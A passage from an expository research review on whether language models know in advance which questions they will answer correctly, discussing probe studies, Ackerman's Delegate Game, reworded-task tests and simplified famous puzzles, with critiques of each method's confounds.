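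Seo and colleagues found a more stable signal in Llama's output probabilities. They told the model to answer in one word and measured how much probability it gave to its leading choices for the first token. On ParaRel, this measure scored 0.692 on familiar topics and 0.731 on new ones, where it did better than the activations. Because the signal comes from the start of an answer, it is more closely tied to the model's attempt than the question's topic is. It could still reflect difficulty shared across models, because other models may also be unsure about an obscure question.

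### Predictors as large as the model they predict

Using an outsider similar in size to the model it predicts removes the problem of sBERT's limited ability. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

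They then removed the answer, so the predictor saw only the question. The two models were now about equally good at predicting Llama, and also about equally good at predicting Qwen. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted success would do about as well. One would expect this tie if neither model had privileged access, but also if neither had learned much about individual questions.

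The general predictor built by Xiao and colleagues gives better evidence for shared difficulty. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models and compared it with copies that were each trained on a single model's record. Given only the question, the general predictor was two percentage points more accurate. Records of other models' mistakes thus seem to help predict a given model's mistakes. However, the general predictor also had eight times as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain.

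When the predictor's input included the chosen answer, removing the name of the model that gave it lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such ties can hide real self-knowledge. They think of the activations that a question produces in a model as a combination of two parts:

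activations ≈ public information ⊕ private information

Public information is whatever any model could extract from the question, such as its topic or the kinds of entity it names. Private information consists of states specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact. Ashuach and colleagues call private information "privileged knowledge" when it helps predict correctness.

To look for it, they train two probes to predict the same target model's right and wrong answers. One reads the target's own activations for a question, and the other reads a different model's activations for the same question. The premium gap is the difference in their scores:

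premium gap = AUC(own activations) − AUC(best outside activations)

The three main models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Of the five datasets, TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, MATH contains competition problems, and GSM1K contains newly written school arithmetic problems. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model begins its answer.

On the full test sets, there was no premium gap in mathematics. On factual questions, only Gemma's probe beat the best outside source. Gemma's activations were also generally the best outside source for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly, so its probe may have done better only because Gemma encodes questions better.

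Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information, because the more the models agree, the more an outside model can infer about the target's success from its own. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If their errors were unrelated, two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of questions.

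Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10. Someone who knew only which questions B got right could predict A's results with 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.79. A probe on B's activations that detects whether B has recalled the relevant fact can therefore predict A's results well, and a probe on A's activations needs a lot of extra information to beat it.

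The solution Ashuach and colleagues adopt is to test only on the disagreement subset, which in this example is the 20 questions that exactly one model gets right. The item response formula from the previous section shows why this removes shared difficulty. In that formula, the odds that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β are e^(θ − β). If the two models' errors are otherwise independent, then among questions that exactly one of them gets right,

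P(A is the one that is right) = e^(θA) / (e^(θA) + e^(θB))

Because the difficulty β cancels, a score based only on how hard a question is for both models would have an AUC of 0.5 on this subset, however well it did on the full set.

However, the probes must not be trained on the disagreement subset. On those 20 questions, B is wrong whenever A is right. If B's activations encoded whether B would succeed, a probe trained on these questions could predict A's success perfectly by reversing that signal. Ashuach and colleagues avoid this by training each probe on all kinds of questions and testing it only on disagreements.

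### A small advantage on facts

In the main analysis, the target's own activations gave better predictions on the disagreement subset for all nine pairings of model and factual dataset, but gave no advantage in mathematics. The table below shows the premium gap in AUC, averaged over layers, from a version that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a possible outsider.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
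|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

All the gaps on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's gap is. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to be the share of the outsider's shortfall from a perfect AUC that the target's own activations eliminate. That share ranges from 3% to 7% for the three main models. The 5% doesn't mean five more correct predictions in every hundred.

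The same percentages also give the probes' absolute scores. If a gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the shortfall, the shortfall was 0.50, so the outsider scored 0.50 and the model's own probe scored about 0.53. By this calculation, the own-activation probes for the three main models score between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual questions. Even the best layers reach only about 0.59. A model's activations before it answers therefore predict only very weakly whether it will be right on questions where the models disagree.

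The way the subset is chosen may also create some of the gap. In the example of 100 questions, perfect knowledge of B's results has an AUC of 0.79 on the full set but 0 on the disagreement subset, because B is always wrong there when A is right. An outside probe that partly relies on B's recall will rank those questions backwards. It could then score lower than a probe on A's activations that has no private information and performs at chance. This could matter for Gemma on HotpotQA, where its own probe scored about 0.50 and the outside probe about 0.48. The embedding model that Ashuach and colleagues use as a baseline on the full sets would be a fairer comparison. It only encodes text and has no answers of its own, so the selection would not reverse its signal.

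The pattern across layers suggests that the gap is not due to chance alone. On factual questions, the gap is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grows with depth. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually retrieving a fact from memory. But the other model's disadvantage as an outsider could produce a similar pattern if its own recall also becomes clearer in later layers.

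Grading is another possible source of a model-specific signal. Ashuach and colleagues mark a factual answer as correct if it contains any accepted form of the name. Two models can both give the right answer and still get different marks because one uses a form the answer key doesn't list. A probe on a model's own activations might then predict how the model will phrase its answer, which would look like evidence that the activations encode whether the answer is right. Regrading by hand a few hundred answers on which the models' marks differ would show how often phrasing causes the difference.

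### Borderline questions

Models disagree most often on questions that either might get right or wrong, so the subset contains an unusually large share of borderline questions. The premium gap could therefore come from how models represent such questions rather than from privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a general shift should hurt both probes equally, but that the outside probes lose a lot of accuracy while the model's own probe keeps a consistent lead.

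Their figures support this reply only weakly. For the three main models, both kinds of probe lose roughly 0.2 to 0.3 AUC when the test moves from all factual questions to disagreements, and the outside probe loses only 0.004 to 0.032 more than the other. The reply also assumes that only privileged knowledge would make the outside probe lose more. Some extra loss is expected anyway, because the subset consists of questions on which the outside model's result is the opposite of the target's.

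The models answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. One answer from each model can't show whether A nearly always gets a question right and B nearly always gets it wrong, or whether both get it right half the time. Sampling each model 20 or more times on each question would show which is the case. The advantage should be largest where the success rates are far apart if it comes from knowing which facts the model has stored, but should shrink there if it comes from borderline questions.

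### Why mathematics may differ

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any capable model can detect. Another possible explanation is the timing of the measurement. The models' answers to factual questions were at most 32 tokens long, so by the end of the question a model may already have retrieved the answer or failed to. In mathematics, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and the probe read the activations before they wrote any, so there may not yet have been a private state to find. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models also failed to predict properties of their longer responses, such as the main character of a story they would write.

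The mathematical evidence also comes mainly from MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 problems, compared with only 142 to 216 on GSM1K. The result applies to predictions made before a model starts solving a problem. A model halfway through may well have information that an outsider lacks.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of a question the probe needs. They kept only the names and nouns, put them in a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and read the target model's activations for that sentence. On MATH, this preserved about 76% of the original probe's lead over chance, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate harder topics. It preserved 54% to 75% of the lead on the factual datasets and none on GSM1K, where nouns such as "savings account" reveal little about the calculation.

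This fits the surface-cue explanation well for MATH but is ambiguous for facts, because the activations for a person's name may reflect both how obscure the person is in general and whether this model knows anything about them. Repeating the experiment on the disagreement subset with another model's activations would help separate the two.

### How much there is to know

A test can find self-knowledge only if models differ in something they could know about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimate how much they differ across nine evaluations of behaviour, using models from six laboratories. They measure how often each model does something under various conditions and calculate

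self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured rates. If the other models' average predicts a model's rates as well as the random error allows, r_pool equals c and the share is zero.

The model-specific share is only about 0.04 for capability, measured by subject on MMLU questions, but as high as 0.97 on evaluations of how agents follow policies. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so the other models' average reaches about 98% of the ceiling for capability. A failure to find self-knowledge about capability is therefore weak evidence that models lack it, because there was almost nothing model-specific to find.

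Blandfort and Pawar use the share to rank evaluations and warn against reading it as an exact quantity. The share depends on which models are compared and on the estimated ceiling. It is also an upper bound, because a model may differ from the others in ways it could never report.

The two results are compatible because their figure describes whole subjects, while the disagreement subset concerns single questions. Two models can each get 70% of history questions right and still miss different ones, so subject averages would not show whether a model can tell which particular facts it knows.

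The models were also poor at predicting the part of their success rates that they have in common. When they saw the questions, their predictions of their own success rates by subject had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured rates. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did nearly as well, at 0.40, while the average of the other models' measured rates reached 0.83. General knowledge of difficulty could explain most of what the models got right about themselves, but they knew much less about difficulty than could be learned from the other models' results.

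### Common training data or inherent difficulty

When models succeed and fail on the same questions, there are at least two possible reasons. A question may be difficult for any system of this kind, such as a calculation with many steps that must all be correct, or its answer may rarely appear in the text that all the models learned from. Researchers can't separate these reasons by comparing existing models, because developers trained them on much the same public text. The same problem affects the claim that mathematical difficulty comes from the structure of the problem, since common types of problem also have more worked solutions online.

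Researchers could test whether a question is hard because information is scarce or because it is inherently difficult by training otherwise identical models on different texts. If information is scarce, adding relevant text to one model's training data should make the question easier for that model alone. If the difficulty is inherent, the added text should make little difference.

Even that experiment wouldn't show what a model bases its prediction on. Suppose two models both fail to recall an obscure date, and each lowers its confidence because of its own failure. Each would also predict the other's mistake, so a comparison between them would find no privileged access, although both had used a signal from their own processing. This result would show that an outsider could have made the same prediction, so a model's success can't count as evidence that it used information about its own state.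 It wouldn't prove that the model relied on the question's reputation instead.

An experimenter could control for this confound by inventing several hundred facts and teaching each one to only one of two copies of a model, chosen by coin toss. A question's wording and apparent obscurity would then be unrelated to which copy knew the answer. A copy that predicted its own successes, including on questions where the other copy failed, would have to be drawing on what it had learned. The experimenter would still need to keep the training record from the copy and check that it wasn't answering each question first and basing its prediction on the result.

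## The Delegate Game

A model's behavior can also show its estimate of its own chances of answering correctly. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, from a September 2025 paper he presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a model chooses whether to answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The idea comes from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

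A model's choice to delegate a task isn't necessarily better evidence that it knows its own abilities than its stated confidence is. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that delegated 10.5% of easy tasks, 25.5% of medium ones and 41.5% of hard ones, and presents this as the system recognising difficulty. Agents that delegated any task that looked hard would show the same rise.

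### How the game works

Each model first takes a baseline test on the whole question set, without any teammate. Ackerman records whether each answer is right and, on multiple-choice questions, the entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer letters, or how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities is 2 bits if it gives 25% to each of four letters, and 0.24 bits if it gives 97% to one letter and 1% to each of the others. Only some providers return these probabilities.

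The questions come from GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short-answer factual questions, many of them obscure. The two sets differ in subject and format, so Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Average accuracy was 48% on multiple choice and about 23% on short answers, so there were plenty of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

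The game has two phases. In the first, the prompt shows 50 questions from the same set, the model's own ungraded baseline answers, and whether the teammate got each question right. The teammate is simulated, and Ackerman sets its accuracy. In the second phase, the model sees new questions and either answers or replies "T" to delegate. The model is scored only on the team's total. If the teammate is right 40% of the time whatever the question, the model's best policy is to answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

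Ackerman included the teammate partly because of the confound. To judge when to delegate, the model has to estimate difficulty from the teammate's record, and this estimate will differ from the one it learned in training. He hoped this would make the model rely less on the estimate from training.

But the record may change only how many questions the model delegates, not which ones. A model could use the 40% in the record to set its cut-off and still delegate the questions reputed to be hardest.

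### Holding difficulty cues constant

Ackerman's main protection against the confound is therefore statistical. A partial correlation is the correlation between two quantities after removing whatever a third quantity predicts about each of them. If x is the decision to answer, y is a correct answer at baseline and z is a measure of how easy the question looks, then

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

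Suppose a model decides whether to answer a question based on the question's reputation for being easy, plus some noise. Suppose also that this reputation correlates at 0.5 with both the decision to answer and the correctness of the answer. If nothing else connects decision and correctness, they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the model has no information about its own attempt. Holding reputation constant makes the numerator of the partial correlation 0.25 − 0.25, so the partial correlation is zero. It would stay positive if the model also used a signal from its own processing.

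Ackerman controls simultaneously for question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters, and the descriptions that come with each dataset. For GPQA, these descriptions are subject area and human difficulty ratings, and for SimpleQA, they are topic and answer type. For models that return token probabilities, he also controls for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

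SimpleQA's descriptions include no difficulty rating, so the model's own estimate is the only measure of human difficulty for those questions. Even that is unavailable for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which don't return token probabilities. As with the exam questions above, these stated estimates may also understate the model's knowledge of difficulty.

### Results by model and dataset

Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Many models had a statistically significant correlation on at least one set, but few had one on all four. Newer models tended to do better. Neither the kind of question nor the answer format made a significant difference.

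A correlation of 0.3 is stronger than it sounds, because correctness is a poor proxy for a model's internal confidence. The probability a model gave its leading answer at baseline predicted whether that answer was right with an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose a model at the top of that range gets half the questions right and answers exactly when this probability is above its midpoint. If the probabilities for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, its decisions would correlate with correctness at about 0.37, so even perfect use of the signal would leave the score well below 1.

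Baseline entropy avoids this problem because it measures the model's uncertainty directly. Its partial correlation with delegation was significant for most models that return probabilities, with a maximum of about 0.5 according to Ackerman's conference poster. Models in thinking mode had lower correlations. They have usually settled on one letter by the time they answer, so their entropy varies too little to correlate strongly with delegation.

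In the project's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, the models that did best were Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model, which had significant results on all four question sets after controls. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Eight of 11 models were more accurate than usual on the GPQA questions they chose to answer, but only two were on SimpleQA. The report attributes much of this gap to models delegating too often or too rarely, or changing right answers to wrong ones during the game. When Ackerman correlated decisions with baseline correctness, the results on the two datasets looked much more alike.

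Only Sonnet 3.5 used this ability to raise the team's score above what it would have been by always answering or always delegating. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Choices that follow the wrong cues

The clearest evidence of the confound is in the first interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*. In the regression it reports for GPQA, the model delegated more of the questions that people had rated difficult, although its own accuracy did not vary with those ratings. The prompt did not include the ratings, so the model must have responded to something in the questions that correlates with human difficulty. Doing so did not help the team.

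Sonnet 3.5 made similar mistakes on SimpleQA. It kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although it was about as accurate on them as on the rest, and question length predicted its choices but not its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the first-phase record and the new questions, guessed which questions Sonnet 3.5 would get right, and these guesses helped predict what Sonnet 3.5 delegated. After controlling for the guesses and other cues, Sonnet 3.5's baseline correctness still predicted its decisions, but Grok 3's baseline correctness no longer quite predicted its own. Grok 3 later had significant results on every set, so the conclusion about a single model probably depends on the version of the game and the controls used.

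These results come from a condition in which the prompt also included marks for the model's own earlier answers. Models delegated better on SimpleQA with those marks than without them, and their comments repeatedly cited the record. Using that record is a sensible way to play, but the information comes from the prompt, so the strategy needs no internal signal.

Across Ackerman's full results, nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy, so models were delegating kinds of questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them. Together, surface cues and the models' estimates of human difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own correctness or entropy did.

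### What the teammate adds

To find out whether the game reduces reliance on such cues, Ackerman also asked the models that return probabilities how confident they were of getting each question right. Decisions in the game were mostly less strongly related to surface cues, and more strongly related to baseline entropy, than these ratings were. The game is therefore a better test than asking for confidence, though cues still heavily influence the decisions.

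This comparison can't show that watching the teammate is the reason, because a rating and a choice differ in many other ways, including that only the choice has a goal. The Pass Game comes closer to isolating the teammate's effect. It has no teammate, and the model either passes on a question or answers it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Estimated human difficulty predicted decisions better in the Pass Game, by 0.07 in AUC. Baseline entropy predicted them slightly better in the Delegate Game, by 0.036, a difference that fell just short of significance. But the Pass Game also changes the scoring. Answering is worthwhile there above a 50% chance of success, whereas the cut-off in the Delegate Game depends on the teammate's accuracy.

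A more direct test would use two teammates with the same total score, one who fails mainly on questions that people find hard and one who fails mainly on questions that people find easy. If the teammate's record replaces the view of difficulty that the model learned in training, the model should delegate different questions to each. If it delegates the same questions to both, the record has only set the cut-off for delegating.

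### The question on the forum

In a comment on *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, which Ackerman had posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether a model could produce the results simply by delegating the questions it recognized as harder, without any clear model of itself or its teammate. Ackerman replied that he had built the Delegate Game, instead of letting models pass on questions, because of this worry. He added that all the models delegated less when the teammate did badly, and that a model's prior performance and entropy predicted its delegations better than human difficulty ratings did.

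A model that ranks questions by reputation could also delegate fewer of them to a weak teammate, so the point about the teammate doesn't answer the objection. The comparison with human ratings is a better reply, though a model might do well on it just by recognising the questions that most models miss.

The same reader suggested having the model decide whether to delegate before it picks an answer. Ackerman had avoided this because he wanted the model to think about what it might answer, not go by whether the question looked hard. But it was worth trying because delegation could otherwise follow the entropy of the answer probabilities without the model assessing its confidence. Models in the game output whichever reply has the highest probability. Suppose "T", the reply that delegates, always gets 30%. If the remaining 70% goes to one letter, the model answers. If it splits evenly between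 four letters, each gets 17.5% and the model delegates.

Ackerman later tested this with a version in which the model first output only its decision. The models he selected for the test still generally delegated in line with their baseline entropy, but the effect was smaller. Competition between letters may therefore explain part of the original result. Such competition would be a poor form of self-awareness, but it differs from the confound because the split between letters comes from the model's own processing of the question.

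### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, is not shown its earlier answer, and reads that this answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It then has to choose a different one. Because any change of prompt can alter an answer, Ackerman compares the rate of change with that under a neutral message saying that the earlier response was lost:

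normalised lift = (change rate in game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. The best models changed their answers at most half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised change rates, on both question sets, that Ackerman could not attribute to random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise.

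The confound can affect this game much less, because knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a model work out whether it chose B or C last time. Difficulty can still matter indirectly, as models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. But success in this game doesn't validate success in the Delegate Game. GPT-4.1, for example, is among the strongest models here but unimpressive at delegating.

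### Where adjustment falls short

Post-training can leave a model with habits that hide self-knowledge. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate's record was perfect, and Ackerman suspects that this hurt GPT-5's performance. Reluctance to delegate also limits the score. If a model gets half the questions right and delegates only 5% of them, the correlation between its decisions and its correctness can't exceed 0.23, even if it would have missed every question it delegates.

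The same training might teach a model which kinds of question it is bad at. Ackerman doubts that this explains everything, because models from many developers succeed, even on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have trained them for. This argument counts against training on particular questions as the explanation, but less so against a general habit of delegating anything obscure, which a model could apply to facts it had not seen in training.

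Both question sets are public, and all the models came out after GPQA. The models may have been trained on GPQA's questions, possibly with the difficulty ratings included, and the game should exclude knowledge that comes from memorised ratings.

Adjustment removes only the cues that the experimenter has measured, and only as far as the measurements are accurate. In the earlier example, the model's decisions depended entirely on reputation, and its partial correlation fell to zero. Suppose the experimenter can't measure reputation and instead uses a human rating that correlates with it at 0.5. The rating then correlates at 0.25 with both the decision and correctness, and the partial correlation is (0.25 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.20. With these invented figures, a model with no self-knowledge would score two thirds as high as the best result in Ackerman's data. Adjustment can also remove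 evidence of self-knowledge. If a model detects that it is losing track of long questions, holding length constant discards part of that signal.

The share of other models that got each question right at baseline could serve as a further control, by the same logic as cross-model prediction. Adding it would take little extra work because the models answered the same questions, and it would also capture shared difficulty that no descriptor in the dataset records.

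Changing the task avoids the need to identify every input feature that a model might be using. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, the models' performance fell closer to chance. In a Delegate Game with generated tasks, the experimenter could likewise vary difficulty separately from appearance, which would remove much of the correlation between success and cues that nobody had thought to measure.

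## Reworded problems and simplified puzzles

An experimenter can reword a task without changing its difficulty, or keep most of the wording and remove what made the task hard. If rewording alone makes a model less confident, its earlier confidence probably depended on having seen the task or its wording before. If a model still treats a famous puzzle as hard after it has been made trivial, the model is probably relying on the puzzle's reputation. Both inferences require knowing how hard the new version is for the model, which is easy to misjudge.

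### Tasks that models wrote and then rejected

Kale reworded tasks in *Mirage of Mastery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Four models each wrote tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. A task went on to the next stage only if the model confirmed, in response to a separate prompt, that it was feasible.

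Kale then altered each task in three steps. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, replaced technical terms with others from the same field and changed some of the relations between the things described. Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, while the data stayed in English. Finally, a simple rule changed every number by about 15% and reordered any list whose order didn't matter. The model that wrote the task then had to answer the altered version or mark it infeasible.

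The resulting score, called MIRAGE, is the average share of altered versions that the model marks infeasible:

MIRAGE = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[F(Pⱼ(τᵢ)) = 0]

Here τᵢ is one of the m original tasks, Pⱼ(τᵢ) is one of its n altered versions, and F is 1 if the model judges a version feasible and 0 otherwise. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each model wrote 34 tasks per field, each with three altered versions, which makes 408 judgements per model.

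| Field | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Technology | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Engineering | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| All four fields | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Kale takes a high score as a sign that the model judged the original task feasible because it remembered the data or the solution, and so overestimated its ability to reason.

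### Verdicts that can change in only one direction

Every task in this experiment starts with a "feasible" verdict, so a verdict can only change to "infeasible". A judge that said "feasible" at random 55% of the time would score 0.45, almost the same as Claude, without reading the task or using any memory of it.

The confirmation step answers this objection only if some tasks are more likely than others to get a "feasible" verdict. If every task has a 55% chance, a task that has passed twice is still 45% likely to fail a third judgement. If instead half the tasks get "feasible" 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the judge still returns "infeasible" 45% of the time overall. But 95% of the tasks that pass twice then come from the first half, and only 13% of all tasks that pass twice will fail a third judgement. Of the tasks that pass once, 23% will fail the next judgement.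 The one-pass figure may describe Kale's procedure better, because the first "feasible" came with an instruction to write a feasible task.

Random variation is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which would have to call 79% of tasks infeasible by chance. The change of prompt could explain their answers, however, because the last prompt offered "infeasible" as an alternative to working out an answer, and the earlier ones were worded differently. Kale also had the models write tasks at a sampling temperature of 1, which makes their output more varied, and judge the altered versions at 0. If the last prompt made the models more likely to answer "infeasible", they would have rejected many of their original tasks under it too.

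To measure this, the experimenter could give each model its original, unaltered tasks again, with the final prompt and settings, and count how many it now called infeasible. Kale reports no such retest. If GPT-4o rejected 60% of the unaltered tasks, the alterations would account for only 19 of the 79 percentage points in its score. With the adjustment used in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the effect would be (0.79 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.48. If GPT-4o rejected 5%, the alterations would account for nearly the whole score.

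There is some reason to expect a high baseline of inconsistency. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) tested whether models answer consistently about items they wrote themselves, and whether they change their answer when an edit, such as moving a date back by one day, should change it. No model did well on both tests. *KnowRL* (2025) treats models' "persistent wavering" about the limits of their knowledge as a general problem, and trains them to be more consistent.

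Kale could also have kept the tasks that models called infeasible and altered those too. Inconsistency in the models' answers would then change some verdicts from "infeasible" to "feasible". If the original confidence came from memory, the alterations should mostly change verdicts from "feasible" to "infeasible", and should do so more than the retest does.

### Whether the altered tasks were equally hard

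The alterations may have made some tasks harder, or impossible. A 15% increase turns a blood pH of 7.4 into 8.5, which no patient survives, and a probability of 0.9 into 1.035, which is impossible. A model would be right to mark such tasks infeasible. Many quantities in science and medicine have narrow plausible ranges, so impossible values could raise scores there even without memorisation. Kale attributes the high scores in those two fields to standard jargon and textbook problems, but only science has high scores for all four models. Medicine is Mistral's lowest-scoring field, and DeepSeek scores highest on technology.

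Translation poses a similar problem. A prompt with German instructions and English data is unusual, and a technical term that has been both replaced and translated may no longer mean quite what it should. Kale had subject experts remove versions that vocabulary or inconsistent data had made harder. In their preprint, Kale and Nadadur (2025) mention only manual spot checks on 10% of the samples, yet the scores are identical to Kale's to two decimal places. Either the experts had already done their work when the preprint appeared, or their removals did not change the scores at that precision. Even careful experts judge difficulty for people, and a task can remain just as easy for a physician after the changes but become harder for the model.

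The evaluation does not measure whether the model can solve the tasks. If a model marks an altered task infeasible but solves it when told to answer anyway, it is underconfident about the new version, and its confidence in the original may have been justified. The score indicates the inflated self-knowledge that Kale describes only if the model could solve neither version, or could solve the original by recall alone.

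A low score wouldn't show self-knowledge either. A model that had learned from its training text that dosage calculations are easy would call every version of such a calculation feasible and score 0, whether or not it could do the calculation. MIRAGE is designed to detect dependence on a particular task's wording and data, but a model can still rely on what it has learned about the difficulty of that kind of task after all three alterations.

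Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Kale reports a second score, SKEW, the share of pairs among a task and its three altered versions that received different verdicts. If the model rejects all three versions, three of the six pairs differ, so SKEW is 0.5. Rejecting only one or two gives a higher SKEW per rejection. Mistral's MIRAGE score of 0.96 in science therefore requires a SKEW of at least 0.48, but its reported SKEW is 0.34. Claude's overall SKEW, 0.32, is lower than its SKEW in each of the four fields, which is impossible for an average of them. Kale's code is public, so someone could check whether the errors affect the MIRAGE scores too.

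### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and edited each by hand, changing the wording as little as possible, until the answer was obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

One of the original problems describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their starting numbers must differ by a multiple of three. No two of 13, 15 and 17 do. The simplified version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the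 purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

In another puzzle, a hundred people walk past a hundred lockers, each changing a different set of doors, and ten lockers end up open. The simplified version stops after the second person closes every other door, which leaves fifty open, but Gemini still answered ten.

To check that models could handle the simpler logic, Malek and colleagues moved 64 simplified puzzles with short answers to a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, first on all 97 puzzles and then on the 64.

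| Model | Original, 97 | Simplified, 97 | Original, 64 | Simplified, 64 | New setting, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the simplified puzzles than on the originals, with drops ranging from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text gives the range as 9.1 to 54, which doesn't match its table.) All nine models tested in the new setting did better in it than on the simplified puzzles with their original story. On the 64 puzzles with short answers, o3 did no worse on the simplified versions.

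The models' written solutions support the explanation that they were recalling the originals. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle or its solution in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases o1 gave a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become one colour, but it used the remainder argument that the original needs and never mentioned that two of the groups could pair off.

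Malek and colleagues selected the puzzles in a way that makes both effects look larger. They instructed the writers to check that large models still gave the original solution to a simplified puzzle, and to try another edit if the models didn't. For the new settings, a model (o1 or a version of Gemini Flash) rewrote the puzzle, and had to write another version if it failed to solve its own. The selection therefore favored simplified puzzles that models tend to get wrong and puzzles in new settings that at least one model got right. This could explain much of o3's gain, which is only about three puzzles out of 64. It is less likely to explain GPT-4o's 19-point gain, because GPT-4o did none of the rewriting, although a puzzle that is easy for o1 may be easy for other models too. Writing both sets without using any model would remove the bias.

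### Riddles without the trick in 2026

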